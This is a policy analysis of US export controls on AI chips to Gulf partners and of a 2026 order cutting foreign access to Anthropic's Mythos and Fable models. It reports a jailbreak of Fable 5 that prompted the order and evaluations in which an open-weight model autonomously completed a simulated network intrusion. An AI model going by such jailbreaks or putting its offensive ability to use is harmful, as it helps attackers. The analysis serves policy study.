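BIS applied the chip controls through country groups it already used for other goods. Group D:5 holds countries under an American arms embargo, including China, and group D:4 holds countries that Washington watches because of missile technology. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were all in D:4, so their access to AI chips came to depend on a list made for missile technology. About 40 countries needed licences before the latest changes, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

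The 2023 rule also added a headquarters test. A company needs a licence wherever it operates if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. Without this test, a Chinese company could have bought chips through a subsidiary in Frankfurt.

### Three tiers and a cap

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader system, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the framework aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving countries that accepted security conditions access to large clusters.

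The framework required a licence by default for advanced chips everywhere, then sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Japan, South Korea, Britain and France, could buy chips almost freely, while China and other countries under arms embargoes were almost completely barred. Most other countries, including the UAE, Poland and Switzerland, faced a national cap, though companies that met strict security conditions could apply to exceed it.

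The cap was measured in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so its TPP is about 15,800. The default cap of 790 million TPP per country through 2027 was therefore enough for about 50,000 H100s.

At 35% utilisation over 100 days, 50,000 H100s could do about 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 30% of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. A country that stayed within the cap could not have kept up with the frontier, however much money it had.

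Industry and partner governments protested. Microsoft and Nvidia argued that strict rules would drive allies to Chinese suppliers (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the framework's requirements were due to start, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it in the meantime.

The formal rescission took another 18 months. It came in a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Until then, the regulations still required licences worldwide, although BIS had promised not to enforce much of that requirement. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had not completed the notifications to Congress that this policy required, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).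 The older licensing rules stayed in force throughout.

### Deals in place of a framework

Without the caps, Gulf buyers were back under the 2023 system, which has no quota but requires BIS to approve each export. President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025 produced AI agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and the first big approvals came on 19 November. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, provided they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements".

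At the 16-bit speed used earlier, 35,000 GB300-class GPUs come to about 1.4 billion TPP. Each company therefore got permission to buy nearly twice what the diffusion framework would have allowed its whole country by default.

Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, describes the sales as part of a wider "Compute Diplomacy". This approach has clearly been more generous than the framework for a partner on good terms with the White House, but it is also less predictable. Under a cap, a government knows how many chips it can plan for over several years, whereas an approval covers one purchase and the next must be negotiated separately.

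### The UAE's move to group A:5

In July 2026 BIS gave the UAE a standing arrangement through a Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. The rule removed the country from D:4 and from D:3, a list for chemical and biological weapons concerns. It also put the UAE in A:5 with Washington's most favoured partners, partly in return for its support in the war against Iran.

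The promotion now lets approved Emirati buyers receive many goods without individual licences, including some military equipment, space technology and components for civil nuclear power.

The move would normally have ended the licence requirement for AI chips, because BIS was enforcing it only for countries in groups D:1 (a national security list), D:4 and D:5, and exempted any that were also in A:5. But BIS announced that it would keep enforcing the requirement for the UAE on the most powerful chips, and it amended the regulations to name the UAE in the requirement for a less powerful class.

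Covington (2026) notes that BIS was keeping Emirati buyers under licence with a rule it had mostly promised not to enforce. The worldwide licence requirement for the most powerful chips came from the diffusion framework, which BIS had not yet removed from the regulations. The November rule fixed this by giving the UAE its own licence requirement, again with an exception for preapproved buyers.

An exporter can ship without a licence only if the final recipient and every end user in the UAE are on a list called Supplement No. 8, though middlemen don't have to be. The list covers UAE government agencies, G42, Core42 and eight American companies with their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Other companies can apply to be added, and the Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the national security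 adviser.

### Who needs a licence?

| Buyer | Licence for the most advanced chips? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A UAE ministry | No | The list covers all UAE government agencies |
| Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 | The list names it, with an expiry date |
| OpenAI's UAE subsidiary | No | OpenAI's approval extends to its subsidiaries |
| A UAE state-owned company | Yes, unless BIS adds it to the list | The approval for government agencies excludes state-owned companies |
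| MGX | Yes | It isn't on the list, but BIS intends to review its applications favourably |
| Humain, in Saudi Arabia | Yes | Saudi Arabia is in D:4 and has no list of approved buyers |
| A Japanese firm in Japan | Usually no | Japan is outside the groups that need licences |
| A Chinese-owned firm in Dubai | Yes, and BIS presumes that it will refuse | The headquarters test applies everywhere |

The distinction between a ministry and a state-owned company matters in the UAE because the state backs most of the AI industry. The exclusion also covers contractors and grantees of government agencies. The list doesn't name TII or MBZUAI, the two institutions that train most of the UAE's models, and it is unclear whether a government laboratory or a state-funded university counts as an agency. If BIS treats them as grantees, they will need licences to buy their own chips. They could probably still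 rent computing capacity from Core42, because BIS has long advised that renting it out is not itself an export.

Humain can't rely on any standing permission. Its 2025 approval would cover the 27,000 GPUs in its latest Nvidia deal, if enough of it remains unused, but not the gigawatts of computing capacity it plans. American companies also need licences for chips they install in Saudi Arabia, a step Amazon and xAI can skip in the UAE.

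A Japanese company needs to know who its customers are. Under the November rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to any data centre worldwide that provides more than 12 million TPP of remote computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this threshold equals about 750 H100s. By the 16-bit measure, the threshold is only 300 GB300-class GPUs, or about four racks, so a single large Chinese customer could bring a Japanese cloud company under the rule.

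The Chinese-owned firm in Dubai is in the worst position of the eight. On paper, its parent has a better chance of buying Nvidia's H200 at home in China than through the Dubai subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of H200 sales to buyers inside China but kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. The H200 has about 40% of the speed of a GB300-class GPU in 16-bit arithmetic, so the parent still can't get chips as fast as those Core42 can buy.

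The November rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diverted chips. Recipients headquartered in the US are exempt if the required reports are made. These reports are monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Amazon can therefore put chips in a Singapore data centre without the licence a Singaporean company would need.

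In Singapore, as in the UAE, American ownership is the easiest route to chips. In effect, though perhaps not by design, the rules favour partners that own their compute less than those that host American data centres, which is the weakest of the four positions a state can hold.

### Does G42 have to become American?

Under the preamble to the July rule, G42 and Core42 will have to apply to keep their approved status if they "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 6, 2027", a condition that has puzzled export lawyers. The Federal Register gives that date, but *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, a note from the law firm Skadden (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), gives 10 April.

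A note to the list ends both companies' approval automatically on 6 April unless BIS gives notice otherwise. The regulation doesn't mention becoming American, so, taken literally, G42 would need BIS to act to keep its status whether it became a US company or remained Emirati.

BIS also did not define "US company". Experts told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such language in an export rule and didn't know how G42 could comply. G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake or put its most sensitive business under a separate American-controlled board.

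BIS describes the eight American companies on the list as "U.S.-headquartered", and the exemption in Singapore and the other four countries depends on where the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered. If the same standard applies to G42, incorporation alone probably wouldn't be enough while its headquarters and controlling owner stay in Abu Dhabi.

Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company owned mostly by American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. In September, Bloomberg reported talks about selling a majority stake. Microsoft already has a $1.5 billion minority stake and a board seat, according to CoinGape's *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*.

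G42 has made no public commitments. In early November it told EnterpriseAM that it already had substantial American ties, would comply with all applicable requirements and would not comment further on its corporate plans.

A sale to an American buyer would make it harder for G42 to sell sovereign AI. The company offers governments in the Middle East and Africa computing under their own legal and political control, but American law enforcement can use a warrant to get data from an American company wherever that data is. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that American ownership would "fatally compromise" the pitch. A sale would also leave the UAE further from independence, since the country's main owner of AI chips would be American.

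If G42 refuses, it can apply to stay on the list or go back to requesting individual licences, so missing the deadline wouldn't necessarily cut it off. But Stargate UAE isn't due to be complete until 2028, so most of its chips will probably arrive after April 2027. Although OpenAI is on the approved list, G42 will probably own the chips, so deliveries would need a licence if G42 were no longer approved. OpenAI or Oracle could avoid this by owning the chips themselves, but G42 would then have less of the compute.

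The July rule does not limit how many chips G42 can buy before then. G42 could try to stockpile chips, but Nvidia would have to supply them early and G42 would need somewhere to install them.

### What Washington can do about chips already delivered

An export ban is a poor way to stop a particular model once the hardware has arrived. If Washington stopped all sales to G42, the chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working. G42 could finish a training run or start a new one, and serve the finished model for years.

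A ban would also stop replacements and spare parts, but breakdowns would shrink a cluster slowly. If 5% of G42's 35,000 processors failed each year and it could replace none of them, it would still have about 30,000 after three years. Even at 10% a year, it would have about 25,500. The real decline might be faster because large clusters also need working network equipment and cooling, but an owner could use parts from broken machines to keep others going.

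Partner states also depend on US software, and the controls cover software and technology related to the chips as well as the hardware. A cluster cut off from updates could keep running its existing programs, but it would gradually fall behind on security fixes and support for new training methods. Partner states could write some of this software themselves if they had engineers with the skills.

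Obsolescence would set the cut-off state back much more than chip failures would. On the earlier estimate, it would fall about seven months further behind the frontier each year even if none of its chips failed.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also claimed some authority over chips after delivery. General Prohibition 10, a long-standing rule, can make it illegal to use or service goods exported in breach of the regulations. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May to confirm the headquarters test, says that bona fide data-centre operators can keep using and servicing their chips "until further notice". This wording implies that BIS thinks it could later tell them to stop.

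The November rule goes further because it applies to chips already exported lawfully. If a data centre later starts selling more than the permitted amount of computing to Chinese companies, whoever makes that change must get BIS's authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. BIS threatens to restrict the owner's future purchases because it can't easily shut down a foreign data centre.

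The legal basis for this is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that its rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, and that BIS had asked Congress for a law to change that. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered chips whose main remote user is Chinese. A court might disagree, but a foreign company that depends on Nvidia has little reason to challenge BIS in court, since it could win and still wait a long time for its next licence.

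These powers over installed chips concern Chinese customers, and none of them stops a partner state from training its own model. Washington's pressure on an ambitious partner comes almost entirely from its control over future chip supply, so it works slowly against an existing cluster but is very strong against any plan to stay near the frontier.

Washington can also apply that pressure quickly. BIS released the November rule on a Monday, and buyers in Singapore needed licences by Thursday. Japan and the other favoured allies have no guarantee against the same treatment. Their companies buy freely because BIS has chosen not to require licences from them, and the rule includes a way to add more countries.

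### Huawei and other ways round

The obvious alternative to an American chip is a Chinese one, such as Huawei's Ascend AI processor. The main argument against the diffusion framework was that partners might buy Ascend chips instead. Microsoft and Nvidia had a commercial interest in making that argument.

In the clearest case in the Gulf, G42 moved away from Chinese technology when American policy was stricter than it is now. In 2024 it got rid of its Huawei equipment and its stake in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. It evidently valued future American chips more than Chinese ones. Going back to Huawei would put its supply of American chips at risk, and in May 2025 BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could breach American export rules.

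Huawei probably couldn't supply a frontier-scale cluster to the Gulf. Chinese developers are short of chips, and smuggled chips make up a large share of the country's compute. If Huawei could make enough good processors, Chinese developers would have much less reason to use smuggled ones. This evidence is indirect, and it could soon be out of date if Chinese production grows. For now, Huawei looks more useful to a partner as a fallback for running open-weight models, or as a threat in negotiations, than as a replacement for Nvidia.

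Buying from other American suppliers makes a partner state less dependent on Nvidia but not on Washington. AMD's chips fall under the same controls, which is why BIS's rule on sales to China names AMD's MI325X alongside Nvidia's H200. The controls also cover Google's and Amazon's processors if their performance is high enough.

A partner could design its own chip and pay TSMC to make it, but BIS claims authority over advanced AI chips made anywhere with enough American technology, and the November rule keeps that authority in place. BIS also requires a licence when a factory delivers certain advanced chips to a designer that it has neither approved nor authorised. Designers headquartered outside groups A:1, A:5 and Taiwan can't qualify as "authorised", according to Holland & Knight. That excludes Israeli companies, and would exclude a Saudi designer, unless BIS has approved them individually.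 A Japanese or South Korean designer could qualify.

Renting chips abroad is the most practical way around the licence requirement. The new limits on remote computing apply to companies from China, Macau and other D:5 countries, so an Emirati state company that can't buy a GPU without a licence can still rent thousands in Japan or the United States. It could train quite a large model on them and take the weights home. But the chips' owner could end the contract, so renting would be more useful to a partner that wanted a single good model than to one that wanted to keep training at the frontier without permission.

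### What became of location checks?

Washington could enforce its rules more easily if it could remotely check where chips are. One proposed method times how long a chip takes to reply to a server at a known location. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. A server in Abu Dhabi could therefore confirm that a local cluster had not been moved to China.

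The 2025 AI Action Plan recommended using location-verification features, and a bill introduced in Congress that year, the Chip Security Act, proposed making them compulsory for exported chips. The July 2026 rule doesn't require them, even for G42. The November rule instead requires exporters to collect evidence that foreign data centres check their customers' identity and ownership. If a data centre won't provide this evidence, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about a prohibited use.

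In the Gulf, the idea has survived as a voluntary scheme. In February 2026 G42 announced that it planned to develop an "assurance framework" for its American chips. According to Combs, Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee that the framework would use cryptographic tracking and end-user checks. He said it would give American policymakers "total transparency" about G42's clusters in the UAE, and called it a potential model for other large companies.

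That claim is strong given that G42 had only said it meant to build the system. If the system works, it could strengthen the case for renewing G42's approval in April, because BIS considers an applicant's compliance record when it decides who belongs on the list. G42 would give up some privacy to keep its supply of chips. A location check could confirm that a processor was still in Abu Dhabi, but it couldn't identify who was using it from abroad, so BIS would still need the customer records.

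## What happens when Washington cuts off access to American models

Washington can cut a partner off within hours from American AI models it already uses, whereas chip controls mainly limit what the partner can buy next. The Commerce Department first used this power on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic switched both off worldwide and began restoring the publicly available one on 1 July.

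### From the letter to the reopening

The two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, share an underlying system, according to IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026). Mythos is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix weaknesses in their systems before attackers found them. Fable has extra safeguards against hacking and other misuse, and Anthropic had released it to the public only days earlier.

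Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. The Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't sort its customers by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models running.

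On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. The companies and agencies on the list were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026).

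| Date in 2026 | Foreign access to Fable 5 | Foreign access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before 12 June | Open to the public | Selected partners; offered to the EU |
| From 12 June | None | None |
| From 26 June | None | Foreign staff of Anthropic and of the listed American organisations |
| From 1 July | Returning gradually | No general return; Anthropic was to agree wider access with the government |

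Foreign organisations didn't automatically regain access to Mythos when the licence requirement ended. MLex (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it would "coordinate with the government" to widen access to international partners, so those partners were still waiting for Washington's agreement even though the order requiring it had ended. The EU had negotiated for weeks before Anthropic offered it Mythos in early June, and the offer lasted only days.

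Washington may not need a formal order next time. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. Foreign customers kept the access they already had, so they had no sudden shutdown to protest against. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced systems. Tech Policy Press calls the result a "de-facto licensing regime", which is fair for the newest models but not for the older ones that anyone can still use.

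### Was the danger real?

The government acted because researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its compute, had found a jailbreak in Fable 5. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said it made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said this turned up a few minor, known weaknesses that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

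Both accounts come from interested parties. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking ability, which makes a purely technical explanation less convincing. The Pentagon was also fighting Anthropic in court after labelling the company a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But two weeks later officials asked OpenAI to hold back its models too, so they weren't only worried about Anthropic. It seems most likely that officials were really alarmed, and that their bad relationship with Anthropic made the alarm worse.

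The original order made no exception for allies, so their governments lost access too. According to Anthropic, Britain's AI Security Institute had even helped to test Fable's safeguards before its launch.

### Controlling a service instead of a shipment

Export controls normally apply to things that cross a border, such as chips or model weights, which the recipient can keep using after they arrive. Fable's weights stayed on servers under American control, and a customer in Paris sent the model questions and received answers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border in this case as "access to capability rather than possession of technology".

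Before the legal basis was public, Rozenshtein considered whether the Commerce Department was trying to control the model's weights, its answers or access to the running model.

- The weights are the best fit for existing law. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But ordinary customers never receive the weights, so this control would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff.
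- The answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. That would justify blocking every foreign user only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop such answers.
- Access to the running model is the broadest target and the hardest to justify. Foreign use of American software over the internet has not traditionally counted as an export.

Commerce chose to control access to the models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note on the letter. That went against three opinions on cloud software that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought BIS lacked it.

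The letter cited two legal grounds. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking ability gives that concern a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using this power to require licences for every foreign person worldwide.

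Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that normally comes before a new rule. BIS had used such letters before to block chip sales to China. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Because the controls ended within three weeks, the court may have little left to decide, and Commerce could use the same reasoning again without a judge having ruled on it.

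A partner can't avoid this kind of order by choosing a different cloud company. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses using the models through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. A local data centre wouldn't necessarily help either. The order covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports to it, so a similar order to OpenAI could stop the company from serving an Emirati ministry using chips in Abu Dhabi.

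Some of the order's critics want to clarify the government's shutdown power without weakening it. Representative Ted Lieu complains that Washington had to improvise with a trade tool that left it no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act would require frontier companies to keep the technical ability to slow or shut off their most powerful models. Clear thresholds and intermediate steps would make a cutoff more predictable for partners, but the law would also create a permanent ability to cut them off.

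### Weaponised interdependence

Political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of power in a 2019 article, *Weaponized Interdependence*. Global networks tend to develop hubs that everyone relies on, such as the messaging system that banks use for international payments. A government with authority over a hub can cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect.

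The June order was a clear case of the chokepoint effect, as Woodward and Rogoyski argue. Frontier AI also has hubs, namely a few companies' products and the cloud infrastructure behind them. The terms for lifting the order also create a mild panopticon effect. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, which it says helps it study and stop jailbreaks. It has now promised to report malicious activity to the US government, which gives a foreign ministry that uses Fable reason to wonder what might count as malicious.

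Woodward and Rogoyski predict from this theory that coercion encourages others to leave the network, and that repeated coercion makes them leave faster. They think the scramble for alternatives after the June order fits this prediction well.

The theory's prediction about motives is plausible, but a government can want to leave without being able to. The theory is also hard to test on one event, because partners had already started hedging. In February, CNAS's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) reported that many countries were developing their own AI partly in case Washington restricted access or used it as leverage. The June order gave them a real example of what they feared, but some of what they did afterwards would probably have happened anyway.

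### GPS and Galileo

Satellite navigation is the best historical support for the prediction. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and Europe paid for Galileo because Washington could still deny it the signal. Russia also revived GLONASS and China built BeiDou, and the three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars. Europe wanted a replacement even though it had been a US ally for decades and Washington had never switched off its signal.

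The motive applies well to AI and may be even stronger there. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that promises of access are less credible for AI because private companies own the models and have duties to shareholders and creditors as well as to the government. Those companies also have a commercial reason to keep serving foreign customers, who provide a growing share of their revenue, but in June the order overrode that interest.

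The comparison is much weaker on whether partners can build a replacement. Europe could develop its own satellites, but a European AI laboratory would still have to train its models on American chips. Galileo also had a much more stable target than a frontier laboratory would. The hardware for one frontier training run, estimated earlier at $53 billion, would cost roughly as much as all three navigation systems and would need replacing within a few years.

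### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The "Crypto Wars" are the usual example of export controls that failed. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Researchers published the methods anyway, and programmers gave away software that used them. The best-known program was PGP, and the government investigated PGP's author for exporting munitions. American companies complained that the rules hurt their sales without keeping encryption from anyone, and the government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000.

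*What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (Solicitors Journal, 2026) gives two reasons why AI is different from encryption. Companies sell access to their best models over the internet rather than handing out copies, so they can cut a customer off. Even someone who stole a copy would need a data centre to run it, whereas encryption ran on an ordinary computer. According to the article, neither is a perfect defence, since hostile states have data centres and open models keep improving.

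Encryption also didn't go out of date as quickly. Once a good method was public, foreigners had what they needed, and American companies couldn't regain the lead by inventing a better one a few months later.

The comparison with encryption therefore works fairly well for open-weight models but badly for closed ones. Washington could cut off access to Fable in an evening because no customer had a copy, but it can't do the same with a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

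### What partners did afterwards

Partner governments responded quickly with statements and talks. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the episode another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. President Macron warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. At their June summit, G7 governments discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most advanced models.

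The researchers quoted in the same article agreed that the shutdown was a warning but disagreed about how to respond. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", with joint European investment in models, chips and energy-efficient computing. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe couldn't compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, tied to data-centre investment and backed by trade threats. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that Europe lacks the large data centres and power generation it would need, and that Mistral had fallen far behind.

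It is harder to show that the order changed what governments spend. The CNAS index stops in June 2026, so it can't measure the effect. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to stop foreign states from deciding whether Europe has access to important AI, but Brussels published it earlier that month, before the order. South Korea's planned frontier programme is more likely to be a response, because its work on cyber threats addresses a worry that the shutdown raised. But Korea was already funding its own models, so it may have planned the programme anyway.

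The UAE, the partner with the largest disclosed investment, moved closer to Washington instead. In July it accepted easier access to American chips under a rule by which its main AI company is also expected to become American. Access to chips is a separate question from access to models, and officials had probably been working on the rule before June, but the UAE evidently didn't see the shutdown as a reason to walk away. A partner with billions of dollars of American hardware on order may even find it safer to stay close to Washington after a shutdown.

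Companies moved faster, at least in their marketing. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, list these events as responses to the order:

- The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as available across borders.
- Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later.
- Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised a model with frontier capability "without the risk of export controls".

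The order at most affected when Z.ai and Rio released their models and how they described them. They must have done most of the work beforehand, because a model like GLM-5.2 takes a long time to develop. The claim that none of this was coincidence may still be true of Sakana's slogan.

Graylin and Rosenwasser also report rapid growth in the use of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a platform that connects developers to many models. These models accounted for under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Most of that period came before the order, so the rise probably owes more to price and quality. But it does show that many developers already had an alternative they were willing to use.

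The shutdown was also a mild test of losing access to American models. IO+ judged the immediate economic damage in Europe to be limited because the models were so new that probably no company had built its whole business on them. Some businesses had to stop work halfway through a task, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. But customers could still use Anthropic's older models and other companies' models, and the public version was back within three weeks. An order covering every American model for a year would give partners a much stronger reason to build their own, though they would have much less time to do it.

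### Open-weight models as a fallback

The quickest protection against a cutoff is an open-weight model running on local chips. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, for example, is a strong and very large model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so its weights take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Ten GB300-class GPUs, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, could just hold the model, though a working system would need some spare memory. At about $83,000 per GPU, including the building, ten cost roughly $830,000.

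Serving a whole government would take many copies of Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for sensitive government work and critical services would cost tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars. At the price above, $100 million would buy about 1,200 GPUs, enough to run dozens of copies. Most partner states can afford that, but very few could afford to train a similar model.

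Kimi K3 is quite a good fallback for general work, since it rivals Fable on key benchmarks. It is less good for cybersecurity, where the June order did the most damage. The British and American tests described earlier used flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, ahead of the previous best open-weight model's 24%, but never managed the most serious kind of break-in.

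The simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. Ten attempts is a small sample, so Kimi K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 45%. The result still shows that a model anyone can download can sometimes break into a weakly defended network on its own.

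Defenders need some of the same skill, because they have to find a flaw before they can fix it. But these tests measured attacks, so they are only indirect evidence of how well Kimi K3 would protect a hospital or a power grid. The evaluators also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions refuse some of this work, while Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The practical gap for a foreign defender is therefore probably smaller than the scores suggest, unless that defender would otherwise have Mythos.

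Criminals and hostile states can download Kimi K3 too. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a country may lose the best models for its own defence while its attackers keep models nearly as good. This is a good argument against relying entirely on open weights and against including allies in a cutoff, which would take a tool away from friendly defenders while leaving attackers with their substitute.

### Could Washington take away the fallback as well?

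After Kimi K3 appeared, US officials accused Moonshot of training it on the outputs of Fable 5, Just Security reports. Moonshot denied it. The timing supports Moonshot's denial, because the public had been able to use Fable for only about three weeks in total before Moonshot announced its model. Moonshot could have used some outputs late in development, but they are unlikely to explain much of what Kimi K3 can do. Officials still suggested restrictions on Chinese models, including what Just Security calls the "puzzling idea" of applying export controls to imports.

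The proposals split the American industry. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and member companies, asked the government to base safeguards on what a model can do and who uses it rather than on whether its weights are public. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as their attackers' models. The leading closed-model developers did not sign. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic compete with those models.

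The Little Tech letter also distinguishes between a service that a Chinese company runs and Chinese weights that others run on their own machines. This distinction is useful for partners too. With the service, user data may go to China and the company can cut a customer off. A local copy avoids both problems if the operator controls the network, though it could still have faults from its training that are hard to find.

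An American ban on using Chinese model weights would not automatically apply to a ministry in Riyadh or Seoul, and Washington cannot delete copies that already exist. It could instead make chip supplies depend on a partner's promise not to use Chinese models. This has some precedent, since the UAE has already accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its partnership with the United States. A partner that fears losing American models might then have to give up Chinese models, its best substitute, to keep its American chips.

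Beijing could also end the supply of new models, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of lawfully obtained weights and the machines to run them.

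## Security of chips and model weights held in partner countries

Once chips and model weights are in a partner country, the US government depends on others to keep them safe. Smugglers could move the chips to China, an insider could copy the weights, an enemy could attack the data centre, or the host government could seize it. Of these, only an attack is publicly known to have happened in the Gulf. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in March 2026, and Amazon has since given up on recovering some of its customers' data.

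### Smuggling chips to China

Smuggling usually begins with a buyer that looks legitimate. Prosecutors allege that two men used a fake property company in Tampa, Florida, to send Nvidia chips to China (Fortune, 2026). In another case, the US Justice Department alleges that three people ordered servers in the names of Thai companies and planned to send the servers on to China.

Inspections don't reliably catch chip smuggling. In the largest case, US prosecutors have charged three people linked to Super Micro, a California server maker, over a scheme worth about $2.5 billion, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The defendants allegedly used "dummy servers" to fool American inspectors and a hairdryer to remove labels and serial numbers, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*.

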